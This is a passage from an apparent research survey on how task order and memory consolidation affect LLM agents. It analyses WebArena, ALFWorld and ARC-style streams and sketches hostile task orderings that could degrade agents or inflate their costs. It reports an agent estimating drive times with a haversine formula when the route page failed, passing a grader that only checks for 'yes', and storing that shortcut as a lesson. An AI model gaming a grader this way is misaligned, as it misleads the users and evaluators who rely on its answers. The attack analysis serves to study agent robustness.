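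Changes left on the websites by earlier tasks could also explain the results. WebArena grades some tasks by the final state of the website, so an attempt can alter the site for the next one. Unless the testers reset the sites between tasks, a new order could make some tasks harder even for an agent that remembers nothing. Ye and colleagues give only one set of results for the no-memory agent, rather than one for each order, so their tables don't rule this out. The scores of the two methods fit this explanation rather well. They differed by 7.6 points on the code host and 4.5 on the shop in the default order, but ended within half a point of each other on both in the shuffled orders, although the methods store quite different notes.

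There is also evidence against it. When Ye and colleagues changed only the information that goes into the notes, success rose in both shuffled orders but not in the default order, so the notes must cause at least part of the loss. Running the no-memory agent in the first shuffle would show how much of the loss they cause.

### How a workaround spread through memory

Ye and colleagues read some of ReasoningBank's notes to find out what had gone wrong. In the notes for the map site, they found repeated mentions of the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere, even though nothing in the tasks requires it.

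In one task, the agent had to check whether someone could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The directions page did not show a route, so the agent used the coordinates in the page's URL to calculate a straight-line distance of 21.7 km, then multiplied by 1.3 to allow for the roads. It estimated a drive of 20 to 40 minutes and answered yes. The grader checks only that the answer contains "yes", so the attempt counted as a success. ReasoningBank then stored a lesson that recommended using coordinates as a fallback whenever the route fails to load.

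On later questions about travel time, the agent retrieved the lesson into its prompt and used the formula again instead of the site's route planner. Some of those estimates also passed, which led to more notes in favor of estimating. Whether the formula entered the memory at all varied by chance between runs, but the earlier it did, the more often the agent retrieved it. Perfect feedback did not prevent this, because the true score measures whether an answer is right, not whether the method will work next time.

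Task order could make this worse. A rough estimate is enough to answer whether a half-hour drive takes less than an hour, but not to give the exact driving time. If questions with wide margins came first, the shortcut could succeed several times before it failed on a task that needed precision. The directions page would still have to fail at the right moment, and Ye and colleagues did not test such an order.

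The results also don't show that shuffling made this problem worse. ReasoningBank scored below the no-memory agent on map tasks in the default order too, and its shuffled average was about the same. Scores from identical runs in the default order varied by 8.3 points from best to worst with ReasoningBank, compared with 2.8 without memory. The haversine notes therefore do more to explain why runs in the same order differ than why one order does worse than another.

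Other notes failed for similar reasons. Some recommended programming interfaces that the agent could not use from its browser. Others were instructions to ask the user for confirmation, which the test does not support, so the agent could wait until its time ran out. In one shopping task, the agent was asked to show something for jaw bruxism (teeth grinding). It gave medical advice without opening the shop, failed, and saved a lesson about asking patients for more details.

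Ye and colleagues trace these notes to *underspecification*: the model that writes them does not know what the agent is able to do or what the task's author wanted. They tried adding three kinds of information at the note-writing stage:

- the grading rubric and the result for each item in it
- error messages from the website, such as a failed attempt to type in a box
- an instruction to record site navigation and leave out programming interfaces and requests for confirmation

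Each addition helped a little. Together they raised ReasoningBank from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffle and by 1.1 points in the second, and barely changed its result in the default order. Ye and colleagues report that this recovered 31% of the loss. The agent still did worse than with no memory, and the cause of the remaining loss is unknown. A real service would recover less, because a rubric can reveal the right answer. In one example, the rubric names the best-selling product that the agent had missed.

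### Mixed and grouped streams

Yan and colleagues tested task order on a wider range of work, using 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks. The benchmarks cover app automation, function calling, web research, expert-level questions, software repair and customer service for a phone company. Three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) did the tasks with each of five memory methods. The tasks came in three arrangements. In the *isolated* arrangement, each benchmark had its own memory. In the *sequential* arrangement, the agent used one memory for all six benchmarks and worked through them one after another. The *interleaved* arrangement also used one memory, but shuffled all 300 tasks together.

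Memory helped most in the isolated arrangement, by 1.4 points on average, but that gain reflects separate memories as well as task order. The sequential and interleaved arrangements use the same tasks and a shared memory, so comparing them shows the effect of order alone. Their average gains were 0.75 and 0.90 points, respectively, so order appears to have had no effect.

However, the average combines opposite effects. ACE, a method that writes its lessons into the agent's prompt, gained 2.3 points when the benchmarks arrived one at a time and lost 1.3 when they were mixed. The other four methods all did better with mixed tasks, by 0.5 to 1.9 points. An attacker who knew which method an agent used would know which arrangement was worse for it.

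Task order also changed the cost. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, ACE cost $5.79 per task in the interleaved stream and $3.50 in the sequential one, or 65% more for the same tasks. A-Mem, which keeps linked notes and retrieves the relevant ones, cost 20% less in the interleaved stream. Yan and colleagues base these costs on a single evaluation, so they are only a first indication that order can affect cost.

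When the accuracy tests were repeated with three random task orders, some results varied widely. With GPT-5.4 and A-Mem, the agent solved 12%, 54% and 84% of the same 50 customer-service tasks, with nothing else in its memory. If each task were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation would be about 7 points, so successes and failures must have clustered by run. An early note that helped or misled most of the later attempts could cause this, as could a technical fault in one run. Each order ran only once, so the difference may come from the order or from a chance event that could have happened in any order.

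### Agents in a simulated household

Task order made the least difference in ALFWorld, a text-based household where an agent does chores such as heating an egg or putting two objects on a desk. Xiong and Tan (2026), in *EASE*, trained a small model to manage an agent's skills by adding, editing and deleting them after each task. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, they ran the same 120 chores in six orders, starting each time from an empty skill collection. The agent solved 65 to 69 chores (54.2% to 57.5%), depending on the order.

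The six results have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The no-memory agent that Ye and colleagues tested varied by 1.3 and 1.8 points between identical runs on WebArena's map and forum tasks, which are groups of similar size. The comparison is rough because the benchmark and the model differ, but the six orders varied no more than repeated runs of a single order might. Xiong and Tan report one result per order, so they cannot separate the effect of order from variation between identical runs.

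Fine-tuning a model on its own successes may also reduce the effect of task order, if each round of training starts from the original model. In *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, Park, Im and Kwon (2026) built an agent that asks a critic for advice when it is unsure of its next action. After every ten successful tasks, they fine-tuned the original model on the successful actions collected so far. In a single pass through ALFWorld's 134 test tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 78.3%, compared with 24.6% without the critic or the fine-tuning.

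Every update begins from the original weights, so two orders that produce the same successes also produce the same training set. The order can still delay the first update, which requires ten successes. The agent solved 71% of tasks early in the stream, so it would reach ten successes in about 14 tasks. Putting hard tasks first might not delay that by much, because over the whole test the agent solved 75.0% of the hardest tasks and 85.1% of the easiest. Without the critic, a model that solves a quarter of its tasks would need about 40 tasks to reach the first update, and an attacker would have far more to gain from choosing the order.

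### Why the results differ

The measured effect of task order depends a good deal on which orders are compared. On WebArena, the two shuffles differed by only 0.9 points with ReasoningBank and 0.7 with Agent Workflow Memory, which could be due to chance. The agent scored several points higher in the default order, which is structured, than in the shuffles. Xiong and Tan also found a small spread across six random orders, but they did not include an easy-to-hard order.

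To separate the effect of order from chance, a test needs several orders and several runs of each. The total variance of the score S then splits into two parts:

Var(S) = Var(average score of each order) + average of Var(S within one order).

The first part measures how much the orders differ, and the second measures how much identical runs differ. The average for each order also contains some chance variation, so the tester has to subtract the within-order variance, divided by the number of runs per order, from the variance of those averages. On WebArena, almost no variance between the two shuffles remains after this subtraction. Two orders are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation shows how repeated runs, unlike single runs, let a tester separate the effect of order from chance.

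Having only a few kinds of task probably helps as well. ALFWorld has six kinds of household chore, so in almost any random order the agent soon sees an example of each. If the six kinds were equally common among 120 tasks, a given kind would be missing from the first 20 tasks less than 2% of the time. Websites involve many more kinds of task, and a lesson about refunds may never help with a request about a code repository.

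Memory also helps more in ALFWorld, even with a strong model. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory as a Controlled Process* that a graph-based memory raised GPT-6 Luna's success there by 15 to 17 points, depending on the software that ran the agent. A learned controller that decides when to retrieve, merge or delete notes increased the gain to 22 to 24 points. With gains that large, an agent can still do much better with memory than without it when the task order is somewhat worse. On WebArena, memory added only 1.5 points in a favorable order, so a small loss from reordering is enough to make it harmful.

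The kind of memory seems to matter, though the evidence is inconsistent. In the re-test, Agent Workflow Memory put every saved workflow in the prompt, and its score fell in all four shuffled tests. ACE also puts everything it has learned in the prompt, and it did badly when tasks from different benchmarks were mixed. Methods that retrieve only a few relevant notes did better with mixed tasks. But ReasoningBank also retrieves its notes, and its score fell six points on WebArena. Yan and colleagues also tested a method that rewrites the agent's prompt along with its skills and notes, and it did better with mixed tasks than with grouped ones. Retrieval may keep out irrelevant notes from other kinds of work, but as the haversine example shows, it does little to keep out a bad note about the right kind of work.

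Noise can hide moderate effects. When Ye and colleagues increased the number of runs in the default order from three to six, the gap between ReasoningBank's best and worst runs on the shop grew from 3.2 to 8.0 points. Short streams can hide effects too. Jiang and colleagues found that merging and deleting notes lowered their agent's score by one point over the first 100 tasks of a 400-task stream but raised it by eight points over the last 100. Anyone who tested only the first 100 tasks would have concluded that the method hurt performance.

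### What a few shuffles can rule out

If a fraction p of all possible task orders would do serious harm, the chance that k random shuffles miss every one of them is (1 − p)ᵏ. Even if a quarter of all orders were harmful, two shuffles would miss them 56% of the time. Six shuffles without a bad result show only, with 95% confidence, that less than about 39% of orders are harmful. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 such shuffles.

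Even that would not measure performance in the worst order. An attacker needs only one bad order, and the 120 chores in ALFWorld have about 7 × 10¹⁹⁸ possible orders. The regression example with 100 slowly turning lines shows how much worse the worst order can be than a typical one.

The same can happen with notes. In a hypothetical stream of 100 tasks, 10 are easy and each teach the same lesson, and the agent fails each of the other 90 unless it has already learned that lesson. In a random order, it fails about 8 tasks on average before reaching an easy one. If the easy tasks come last, it fails all 90 of the others. Only about one random order in 1,700 puts the first easy task after position 50, so a tester who tried six shuffles would almost certainly call this agent robust. But a dispatcher could produce the worst order by sorting the queue from hardest to easiest.

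How much a hostile order could lower a real agent's score is unknown, but the drop could clearly be larger than the published spreads. In Xiong and Tan's tests, Qwen3-8B solved 39.6% of ALFWorld tasks without memory. An order that kept the agent from learning anything useful could therefore lower its score by about 15 points, several times the 3.3-point gap between their best and worst random orders. On WebArena, the no-memory score isn't a lower limit, since bad notes pushed both methods below it even in orders that weren't chosen to do harm. Running the default order backwards, with the hard tasks first, would be a simple first test of a hostile order there, but Ye and colleagues did not include it.

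## The same trajectories, different memories: one pass against continual updates

In the shuffled tests, a new task order changed both the agent's attempts and the notes it made from them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied the note-making separately. The researchers collected trajectories in advance, gave the same ones to a language model in different arrangements, and tested an agent with each resulting memory bank. Any difference between the banks came from *consolidation*, the step in which a model rewrites trajectories into shorter general lessons. Banks that the model updated bit by bit were much worse than banks it wrote in one pass.

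### Three ways to present the same trajectories

For the test in ALFWorld, the text-based household, the pool held 768 successful attempts, 128 for each of six kinds of chore. The model turned them into lessons on one of three schedules:

- It read the whole pool at once and wrote all the lessons in one pass.
- It made one pass for each kind of chore, and the researchers joined the six sets of lessons.
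- It read a small batch, updated the bank, and went on to the next batch with the updated bank in view.

The test agent received every lesson in its prompt, so poor retrieval cannot explain the results. Memory banks built by streaming in batches scored 17 to 38 points lower than a bank built in one pass over the whole pool, or about 8 to 18 of the 48 test chores. Separate passes for each kind of chore did better than one pass over everything. The streamed banks became less useful faster when batches mixed different kinds of chores than when each batch contained only one kind.

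An attacker who controls only the order of tasks cannot change how often the agent updates its memory, but can decide which tasks share a batch. Such an attacker could therefore exploit only the difference between mixed and unmixed batches. In the attack on gradient descent, the similar tactic of reshuffling examples across batches did far more damage than reordering whole batches. However, Zhang and colleagues did not compare a hostile order with a random one.

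### Grid puzzles with known rules

ARC-AGI is a benchmark of colored-grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. Zhang and colleagues built a generator for similar puzzles, *ARC-AGI Stream*. Each puzzle belongs to one of six families, which determines the objects the rule applies to, and uses one of seven operations. The solver might have to recolor the largest object, or keep only the objects inside a frame. The agent sees ten examples and writes a Python function that should reproduce them. The researchers know every puzzle's family, so they can tell when a model merges lessons that don't belong together.

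The agent has two stores, one for raw episodes (puzzles with their solutions) and one for lessons. It was tested under three regimes. Under *forced consolidation*, it must turn episodes into lessons every round and cannot carry any episode into the next. Under *free choice*, it may keep episodes, delete entries or consolidate. With *raw episodes only*, it may keep or delete episodes but cannot write lessons. The stream supplies either correct solutions or the agent's own attempts.

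### From 100% to about 54%

In the best-known test, GPT-5.4 first solved 19 puzzles without memory. It then received the correct solutions to consolidate into memory and was retested on the same puzzles. With a memory built from all 19 solutions at once, it solved 18. When it instead updated the memory after each puzzle and went through the set ten times, it solved only 10.

The counts show that the model succeeds on about 54% of the puzzles, although Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that it fails on 54%. Zhang's project page, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, gives 54% as the failure rate in one place and as the accuracy in another. Ten successes out of 19 leave a failure rate of 47%, and over ten repeats of the experiment the streamed memory averaged 55.8% success.

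In the repeats, the memory built in one pass averaged 70.0%, so the gap between the schedules was 14 points, compared with 42 in the original run. The 14-point gap is still about four times its standard error.

The starting figure of 100% is probably too high as well. In ten runs without memory, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 19.3 of the 50 test puzzles in ARC-AGI Stream (38.6%). This suggests that the 19 were simply the puzzles it solved in one run, and a second run would miss some of them. If results on different puzzles are independent, the expected number solved in one run but missed in the next equals the variance of the number solved per run. The standard deviation was 1.8 puzzles, so the variance is about 3, and chance alone would lower 100% to about 83%.

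*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi et al., 2026) measured the same effect on other benchmarks. On a rerun, an agent without memory failed 9.7% of the tasks it had solved in at least two of three earlier attempts. Chance therefore explains only part of the fall from 100% to 55.8%.

A wider check covered 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least some of the time. It solved 58.5% of them on average without memory, 55.1% after one round of streaming and 38.5% after ten. The drop between the first and tenth rounds is good evidence that further updates hurt performance, because luck in the choice of puzzles would affect both figures alike. After the first round, the average had barely moved, but the model already failed all ten tries on 11 puzzles. It solved the other 22 about 83% of the time, so the lessons seem to have made it more reliable on some puzzles and misled it on others.

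### Memories that peak and then decline

Continually updated memory often helps at first. In ScienceWorld, a text-based science laboratory, the agent's score peaked around the 20th update and then fell until the 100th. Zhang and colleagues also ran four newer models in OpenCode, a general coding agent, where they could freely inspect, revise and delete their memory. The table shows the percentage of 50 puzzles solved.

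| Model | No memory | Best score | Step of best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 32 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 64 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 64 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 128 | 18 |

Measuring from the best score exaggerates the decline, since the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. Zhang and colleagues measured seven published memory methods this way too, so their finding that every method declined somewhere is weaker than it sounds. Comparing final scores with a no-memory baseline avoids this problem. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 10 points below the baseline, GLM 5.2 ended level with it, and Claude Sonnet 5 was still 8 points above it. An agent can therefore get through its cold start, do well for a while, and then lose its lead over the baseline.

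A second ALFWorld test shows how the memory bank changes during such a decline. GPT-5.4 wrote ten good lessons, and GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, then updated them 200 times. A Qwen3.5-27B agent solved 41 of 48 chores with the original lessons and 22 with the final ones, compared with 19 without memory. By then, 21 of the 38 entries included instructions to light targets with the desk lamp, which matters for only 8 of the 48 chores. In another run, one update replaced 50 lessons with one long lesson, and the same agent solved 13 fewer chores.

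### Which part of the update does the damage

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues streamed the same puzzles in the same order and restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its memory after each puzzle. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved 38.6% of the test puzzles.

| What each update allows | Solved after 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewriting old lessons | 43.2 |
| Adding lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
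| Adding and deleting lessons, with the old ones in view | 64.0 |
| Adding lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keeping the solved puzzles, without lessons | 76.6 |

The first and last figures are averages of ten runs, while the others appear to come from one run each. The first had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across runs, so the increase from 43.2% to 50.0% could be chance. The 20-point gain from hiding the old lessons is less likely to be.

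Hiding the old lessons also removes one way task order can matter. The same trajectories then produce the same lessons in any order, apart from randomness in the model, as they do in ReasoningBank, which only adds notes. When old lessons are visible, an early mistake can distort every later lesson.

Hiding the old lessons helped only when updates were frequent. With eight puzzles per update, the agent solved 56% after 200 steps with the old lessons hidden and 58% with them in view. Larger batches helped even when the model could rewrite old lessons. After 400 steps, forced consolidation reached 59.0% with 32 puzzles per update and 43.2% with one.

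### Three mechanisms and the orders that might trigger them

Zhang and colleagues identify three ways consolidation goes wrong. Their experiments did not include attacks on the stream, so the harmful orders suggested below are inferences.

A model has to decide which episodes belong together before it can draw a lesson from them. Under forced consolidation, GPT-5.4 often merged puzzles from different families. One lesson about objects inside a frame included a step from another family, which was to search outside the frame for an object of the same shape. Under free choice, the model needed 568 examples before its episode store covered all six families.

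An attacker could try to trigger such errors by filling each batch with unrelated tasks, but this would add little to the mixing in a random order. If the six families are equally common, a random batch of eight already contains 4.6 of them on average. Mixing would do more harm to a queue that normally arrives in groups, such as support tickets sorted by department. Unmixed batches don't guarantee safety either, since the update that merged 50 lessons into one happened in a run where every batch held a single kind of chore.

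Repeatedly rewriting a memory can strip its lessons of the conditions under which they hold. One ScienceWorld lesson was to use a lighter, fire or an oven to change a substance's state, which is bad advice when the task is to freeze it. Over a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, an agent with one joint memory finished 203 points behind an agent with a fresh memory for each task. A language-model judge found about five times as many overgeneralized lessons in the joint memory. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports a similar drift in memories about people, where rewriting turned a woman's plan to build an academy into a statement that she was already building it.

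One overly general lesson can hurt an agent's performance. In WebShop, a simulated online store, a model wrote eight workflows from 128 perfect purchases. One workflow was to keep turning the pages of search results until a suitable product appeared, but it didn't define "suitable". Deleting it raised the number of successful purchases from 7 to 14 out of 50 with GPT-5.4-mini, and from 18 to 23 with GPT-5-mini, in one run each.

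The order most likely to exploit this is a long run of simple tasks followed by similar tasks with an extra condition. In ALFWorld, the more updates the model made from plain pick-and-place chores, the more its lessons interfered with chores that required cleaning the object first. For example, a dispatcher could put all the routine refunds before those that need a manager's approval. A few random shuffles would probably not produce such an order.

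An agent can overfit to a narrow stream of tasks. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave the model puzzles from one family, the agent kept solving exact repeats but failed on small variations. The lessons can also become too vague to use. In a run on a single puzzle about recoloring the largest object, the first version of the lesson mentioned maximum size, but after 50 rewrites it referred only to an unspecified numerical attribute of each object.

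A run of near-duplicate tasks could trigger this. An attacker who controls only the order of tasks would have to find them in the queue, which may be easy after an outage, when hundreds of customers report the same fault. An attacker who can choose the tasks could submit them directly. Grouping similar chores improved the lessons when the model read each group in one pass, so the danger comes from rewriting the bank repeatedly during the run.

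### Why mixed streams did better elsewhere

Yan and colleagues found that interleaved streams slightly outperformed sequential ones in 10 of 15 combinations of model and method. They mixed tasks across the stream, but each update drew on a single attempt, so the agent never had to find a common lesson in a software repair and a customer-service call. This may explain why their result differs from the harm seen with mixed batches.

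Zhang and colleagues also put the whole bank in the prompt, as does ACE, the exception that did worse with mixed tasks. Mixing tasks is therefore most likely to hurt an agent that consolidates several tasks at once or reads all its lessons every time.

### Keeping the raw episodes

The simplest remedy is to keep a record of each attempt and never merge the records. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld with GPT-5.4-mini, repeating each test four times. The agent solved 51.6% of chores without memory and 91.1% with all the records in its prompt. It solved 75.3% with memories that ACE had distilled from the same attempts, and 69.1% with those from Agent Workflow Memory. Although Zhang and colleagues call the records raw, a model had summarized each attempt, so the test mainly shows the benefit of keeping attempts separate.

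Consolidation sometimes worked better. On AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that the agent operates by writing code, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 74% of tasks with ACE and at most 70% with the records.

The evidence for letting the model decide when to consolidate is weaker. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that agents with free choice were twice as accurate as those forced to consolidate, but their ten-run averages don't support this. After 400 steps, free choice did better than forced consolidation when the model updated after every puzzle (49.0% against 43.2%), but worse with batches of eight (39.8% against 47.8%) and 32 (55.4% against 59.0%). In a separate test of a free-choice memory, the episodes alone provided nearly all the benefit, and the lessons alone never improved on having no memory.

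More careful consolidation can work. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at IBM that merges two lessons only if following one is equivalent to following the other. It reduced 290 lessons to 191, of which 144 came from a single lesson each. On AppWorld, the full set raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate from 79.8% to 89.3%, while a list of twelve rules written from the same lessons raised it only to 82.7%. Lessons that came up only once were worth keeping, though a summarizer would tend to drop them.

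Two other systems show that repeated consolidation doesn't always ruin a memory, though neither result comes from an adversarial task ordering. *Use and Disuse* (2026) reports near-perfect success on ALFWorld with a system that repeatedly consolidates facts and lessons tied to particular experiences. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) trains a model to consolidate between tasks. On one type of ScienceWorld task, the model matched the 50.0% success of a more conservative consolidator with a memory 24.5 times smaller.

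An agent can also keep both lessons and episodes, as the survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends. In Lee and colleagues' system, WikiTrace, each lesson links to the unchanged trajectory it came from, and the agent can open that trajectory when a lesson looks doubtful. Across eight sets of tasks, the agent averaged 90.2% with WikiTrace, against 87.0% with the same lessons but no links and 79.5% with no memory. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, the links also reduced failures from 6.5% to 4.5%. WikiTrace writes the lessons from each trajectory separately and never edits them, so the order of a fixed set of trajectories should hardly matter. However, Lee and colleagues built the memory before testing and did not update it during the stream.

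### The cost of a growing store

A store that keeps everything eventually becomes too large to read. When Zhang and colleagues hid the old lessons from the model and added new ones after every eight puzzles, the model could not avoid duplicates. The store grew to 4.8 times as many entries as when the model could see the old lessons, and eventually no longer fitted in the prompt.

Near-duplicates also cause problems before that point. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, five tasks each produce the same lesson about reading results page by page. If the agent retrieves only the few most similar notes, copies of one lesson can displace all the others. A run of near-duplicates could therefore harm an agent that never rewrites its notes.

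Prompt length alone had little effect on accuracy in the strongest models. GPT-5.5 scored only 2.2 points lower with 3,200 unsolved puzzles as padding (about 790,000 tokens) than with 400. The larger problem is token cost, because the agent resends its memory to the model at every step. In IBM's tests, the full set of 191 lessons raised DeepSeek-V3.2's token use by 78% per task, while a set of 47 raised it by 27% and still added 5.9 points to its score. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did best with a small selection, solving 55.4% of tasks with about 29 lessons and 51.2% with all 199.

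If the whole store goes into every prompt, an attacker who controls only the task order can make the agent read more tokens without misleading it. The agent rereads each record in every later task, so long records add the most reading when they come first. Suppose half of 100 tasks leave records of 2,000 tokens, the other half leave records of 500, and the agent reads the store once per task. In a random order, it reads about 6.2 million tokens of old records in total. If the tasks with long records come first, it reads 8.1 million, or 30% more, even if it succeeds on the same tasks.

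## How long cold starts last, and how a hostile order could prolong them

Rereading a large store takes work, but an agent with an empty store has to work everything out from scratch. In most measured systems, this early period is short. The amount of extra work depends on how often tasks repeat, and in one experiment it depended almost entirely on which task came first.

### One task in the wrong place

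The clearest measurements come from self-driving research, where the learner is a neural network that updates its weights. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, trained a network to predict where a road user would end up. The network learned four tasks in turn, each covering one kind of road: city merges (task A), highway merges (B), intersections (C) and roundabouts (D). The researchers ran all 24 orders three times with each of four learning algorithms, for 288 runs. The error is the distance in metres between the true end point and the network's closest prediction, measured just after the network learns each task.

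| Position of task A | Error on task A | Average error over the four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First | 21.52 | 6.25 |
| Second | 3.30 | 1.76 |
| Third | 1.87 | 1.42 |
| Fourth | 1.18 | 1.20 |

No other task had this problem. When B, C or D came first, the network's error on it was between 1.04 and 2.77 m.

These figures also show how much the network gained from learning the tasks in sequence. Going by the error on each task when it came first, using a fresh network for every task would give a total error of about 26.7 m over the four tasks. Earlier learning barely reduced the error in the orders that began with task A, which totaled 25.0 m, but the orders that ended with task A totaled only 4.8 m.

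The bad start did little lasting damage. The orders that began with task A had the worst cold starts, but after all four tasks their average error was 1.28 m, slightly lower than the 1.48 to 1.52 m for the other orders. Task order explained 71% of the variation in the error on newly learned tasks. With the first task in each sequence left out, task order explained 26% and random variation between training runs explained 52%. About half of that 26% came from the position of task A.

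Task A has only 5,378 recorded trajectories, compared with 50,905 to 134,269 for the others, and its traffic has the highest median speed. Li, Lin and colleagues cannot say whether the small amount of data, the unusual speeds or both made the network fail. Training first on intersection data cut to the same size would help to separate the two possible causes.

An attacker who controlled only the first position could do nearly all the damage in this experiment, since the choice of first task accounted for 90% to 99% of the order effect on the four main measures. The attacker could have identified the most damaging task to put first from file sizes alone. But each task is a data set of thousands of examples, so its position matters far more than that of one ticket in a support queue. When task A came first, the errors on it ranged from 4.7 to 42.9 m, so even this effect needs repeated runs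 to measure well.

### How quickly stored attempts pay off

*TRIAGE* (Wei, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about a security-monitoring database and reuses its past trajectories. If a question is identical to an old one, the agent runs the stored database query again. If only a value has changed, such as "cameras" instead of "sensors", it puts the new value into a stored template. Neither uses any tokens. For any other question, the language model runs its full reasoning loop, and the agent stores the result.

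The agent used 75,238 tokens over 1,007 questions, an average of 74.7 per question with the cold start included. The results table gives an average of 198.4 for an agent that never reuses anything. Wei describes token use as falling from 198 to 74.7 per question as the store filled, but these figures are whole-run averages for two different agents.

Wei's text also gives hit rates that cannot all be right. Direct reuse peaks at 87% in one passage and at 67% in the next, while in the conclusion 97.6% of questions benefit from past trajectories. In the tables, the agent reused a query directly for 55 questions (5.5%), filled in a template for 564 (56.0%) and ran the full loop for 388 (38.5%). The tables are more credible because their counts fit how Wei built the stream, from 6 daily questions, 15 templates with changing values and about 370 one-off questions. Running the full loop once for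 each of the 21 recurring patterns and once for each one-off question would take about 391 runs, close to the 388 in the tables.

On this reading, the cold start consisted of about 21 questions that each took the full number of tokens. Together they would have used some 4,200 tokens, less than 6% of the total. Wei counts the first 50 questions as the cold start, but many of those would have been one-offs, which use just as many tokens when the store is full. The agent deletes nothing, so no order could have changed the count of 21. A dispatcher could still have put all the one-off questions first, and the operator would then have seen no token savings for more than a third of the run.

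Wei built the data set to demonstrate the idea, not to be statistically rigorous, and real questions may repeat less. A separate test shows that an agent can fail to save tokens overall, however much its questions repeat. When a language model chose the route, each choice used about 224 tokens, more than the full loop that routing was meant to avoid. Total use rose to 272,479 tokens, 37% more than an agent with no reuse used.

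*Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) shows more clearly how the cost changes over time. Its agent saves plans from earlier queries and reuses them on later ones. After the first fifth of the queries, it had found a usable plan 14% of the time, and by the end 48%. The first fifth took 32% of the total cost and the last fifth 11%, but the share rose from 12% in the third fifth to 23% in the fourth. The results cover only one order, so they can't show whether the queries in the fourth fifth were harder or just less familiar.

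An agent that starts with an empty memory can still cost less to run than one with no memory. *AgenticCache* (2026) tested agents that plan actions in a simulated physical environment, starting with an empty store of plans. With GPT-5 on standard tasks, agents using the store cost $3.94 over the whole test and had a 93.3% success rate, compared with $5.32 and 90.0% without it. Missing plans caused only brief delays early on.

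Token use falls much more sharply after the first task in GenericAgent, a system that automates work on a computer. It turns successful attempts into written procedures and later into code. On nine similar GitHub research tasks, it used 222,203 tokens on the first, 66,341 on the second and about 23,000 on each of the last three. The first task took 43% of all the tokens. One repetition brought most of the saving, but token use took several more to level off. The agent switched from written procedures to code on the sixth task. On eight web tasks that it repeated three times each, later runs used 61% to 92% fewer tokens than the first.

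### Worse than no history at all

A memory system can also do badly at first because of what it does when it finds no relevant memory. In *TRACER*, Kher, DK and colleagues (2026) built a system at Microsoft that predicts which tool an agent will need next. It arranges past successful sequences of tool calls in a tree, finds the agent's current place in the tree, and offers the model a few tools that came next in similar conversations. When no past sequence matches, it searches the tools' descriptions.

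When TRACER offered GPT-5.4 five of 128 tools, the model picked the right one 61.9% of the time. Accuracy was 27.7% when TRACER relied only on tool descriptions, and 57.2% when GPT-5.4 saw all 128 tools without TRACER. An empty TRACER, with only descriptions to rely on, would therefore start nearly 30 points below showing the model every tool. This gap would come from the fallback hiding tools that the model needs, not from false lessons.

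Even after the tree is full, the agent still reaches some steps with no matching history. In a test where the correct call always replaced the agent's own before the next step, 12.7% of steps were unmatched. With ten tools available, accuracy on those steps was 42.6 points below the overall 59.0%. When the agent continued from its own choices instead, the unmatched share rose to 36.7%, because one wrong call can put it on a path that no successful agent has taken.

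Kher and colleagues report that showing the model every tool on unmatched steps would raise accuracy on those steps by 38 points on average. They built the tree in advance from a fixed collection of trajectories, so they did not measure how quickly it becomes useful or whether the order of the trajectories matters. They say the obvious next measurement is how quickly the tree becomes useful.

### An invented stream of 100 tasks

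A made-up example shows what order alone can and cannot do to the cost. Suppose a stream has ten families of ten tasks. A task costs 200 tokens if the store has no example from its family and 75 if it has one. The agent stores an example after every task. (The two prices are close to TRIAGE's averages, but 75 is not what reuse cost there.)

In a *grouped* order, the agent does all ten tasks from one family before starting the next. In a *rotating* order, it does one task from each family, then a second from each, and so on. The limited store has room for nine families. When it is full, it drops the family the agent has gone longest without using, a common rule called *least recently used*. The figures for random orders are averages over all possible shuffles.

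| Order | First ten tasks | All 100, unlimited store | All 100, room for nine families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped | 875 | 8,750 | 8,750 |
| Random | 1,587 | 8,750 | 9,875 |
| Rotating | 2,000 | 8,750 | 20,000 |
| Any order, no memory | 2,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

With an unlimited store, the agent uses the same total number of tokens in every order, because it needs 200 for the first task in each family and 75 for each of the other nine. The order affects only when the agent uses them. The first ten tasks take 2,000 tokens in the rotating order and 875 in the grouped one, but most of that gap exists because grouping is unusually favorable. Compared with a random order, rotation increases token use on those ten tasks by about a quarter.

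The rotating order doesn't prolong the cold start. The agent has seen every family by task 10, and each later task uses 75 tokens. In the grouped order, the agent doesn't meet the last family until task 91. Rotation is therefore better for an operator who measures the cold start by how long new families keep appearing, though grouping is better if the measure is early token use.

With the limited store, however, the cold start never ends. The store is full after the first nine tasks of the rotating order. The tenth family then pushes out the first, which the agent needs next. The first pushes out the second, and so on. The agent always lacks the family it needs, so each of the 100 tasks takes 200 tokens.

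Testing on randomly ordered tasks would give little warning of this. In a shuffled stream, the agent lacks a family it has already seen only if all nine others have appeared since. The chance of this is exactly one in ten for each of the 90 repeat tasks, so the agent starts cold about 19 times in total, including its first encounter with each of the ten families. The average cost is only 13% above that of an unlimited store, whereas rotation more than doubles the unlimited store's cost.

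### Moving the cost earlier

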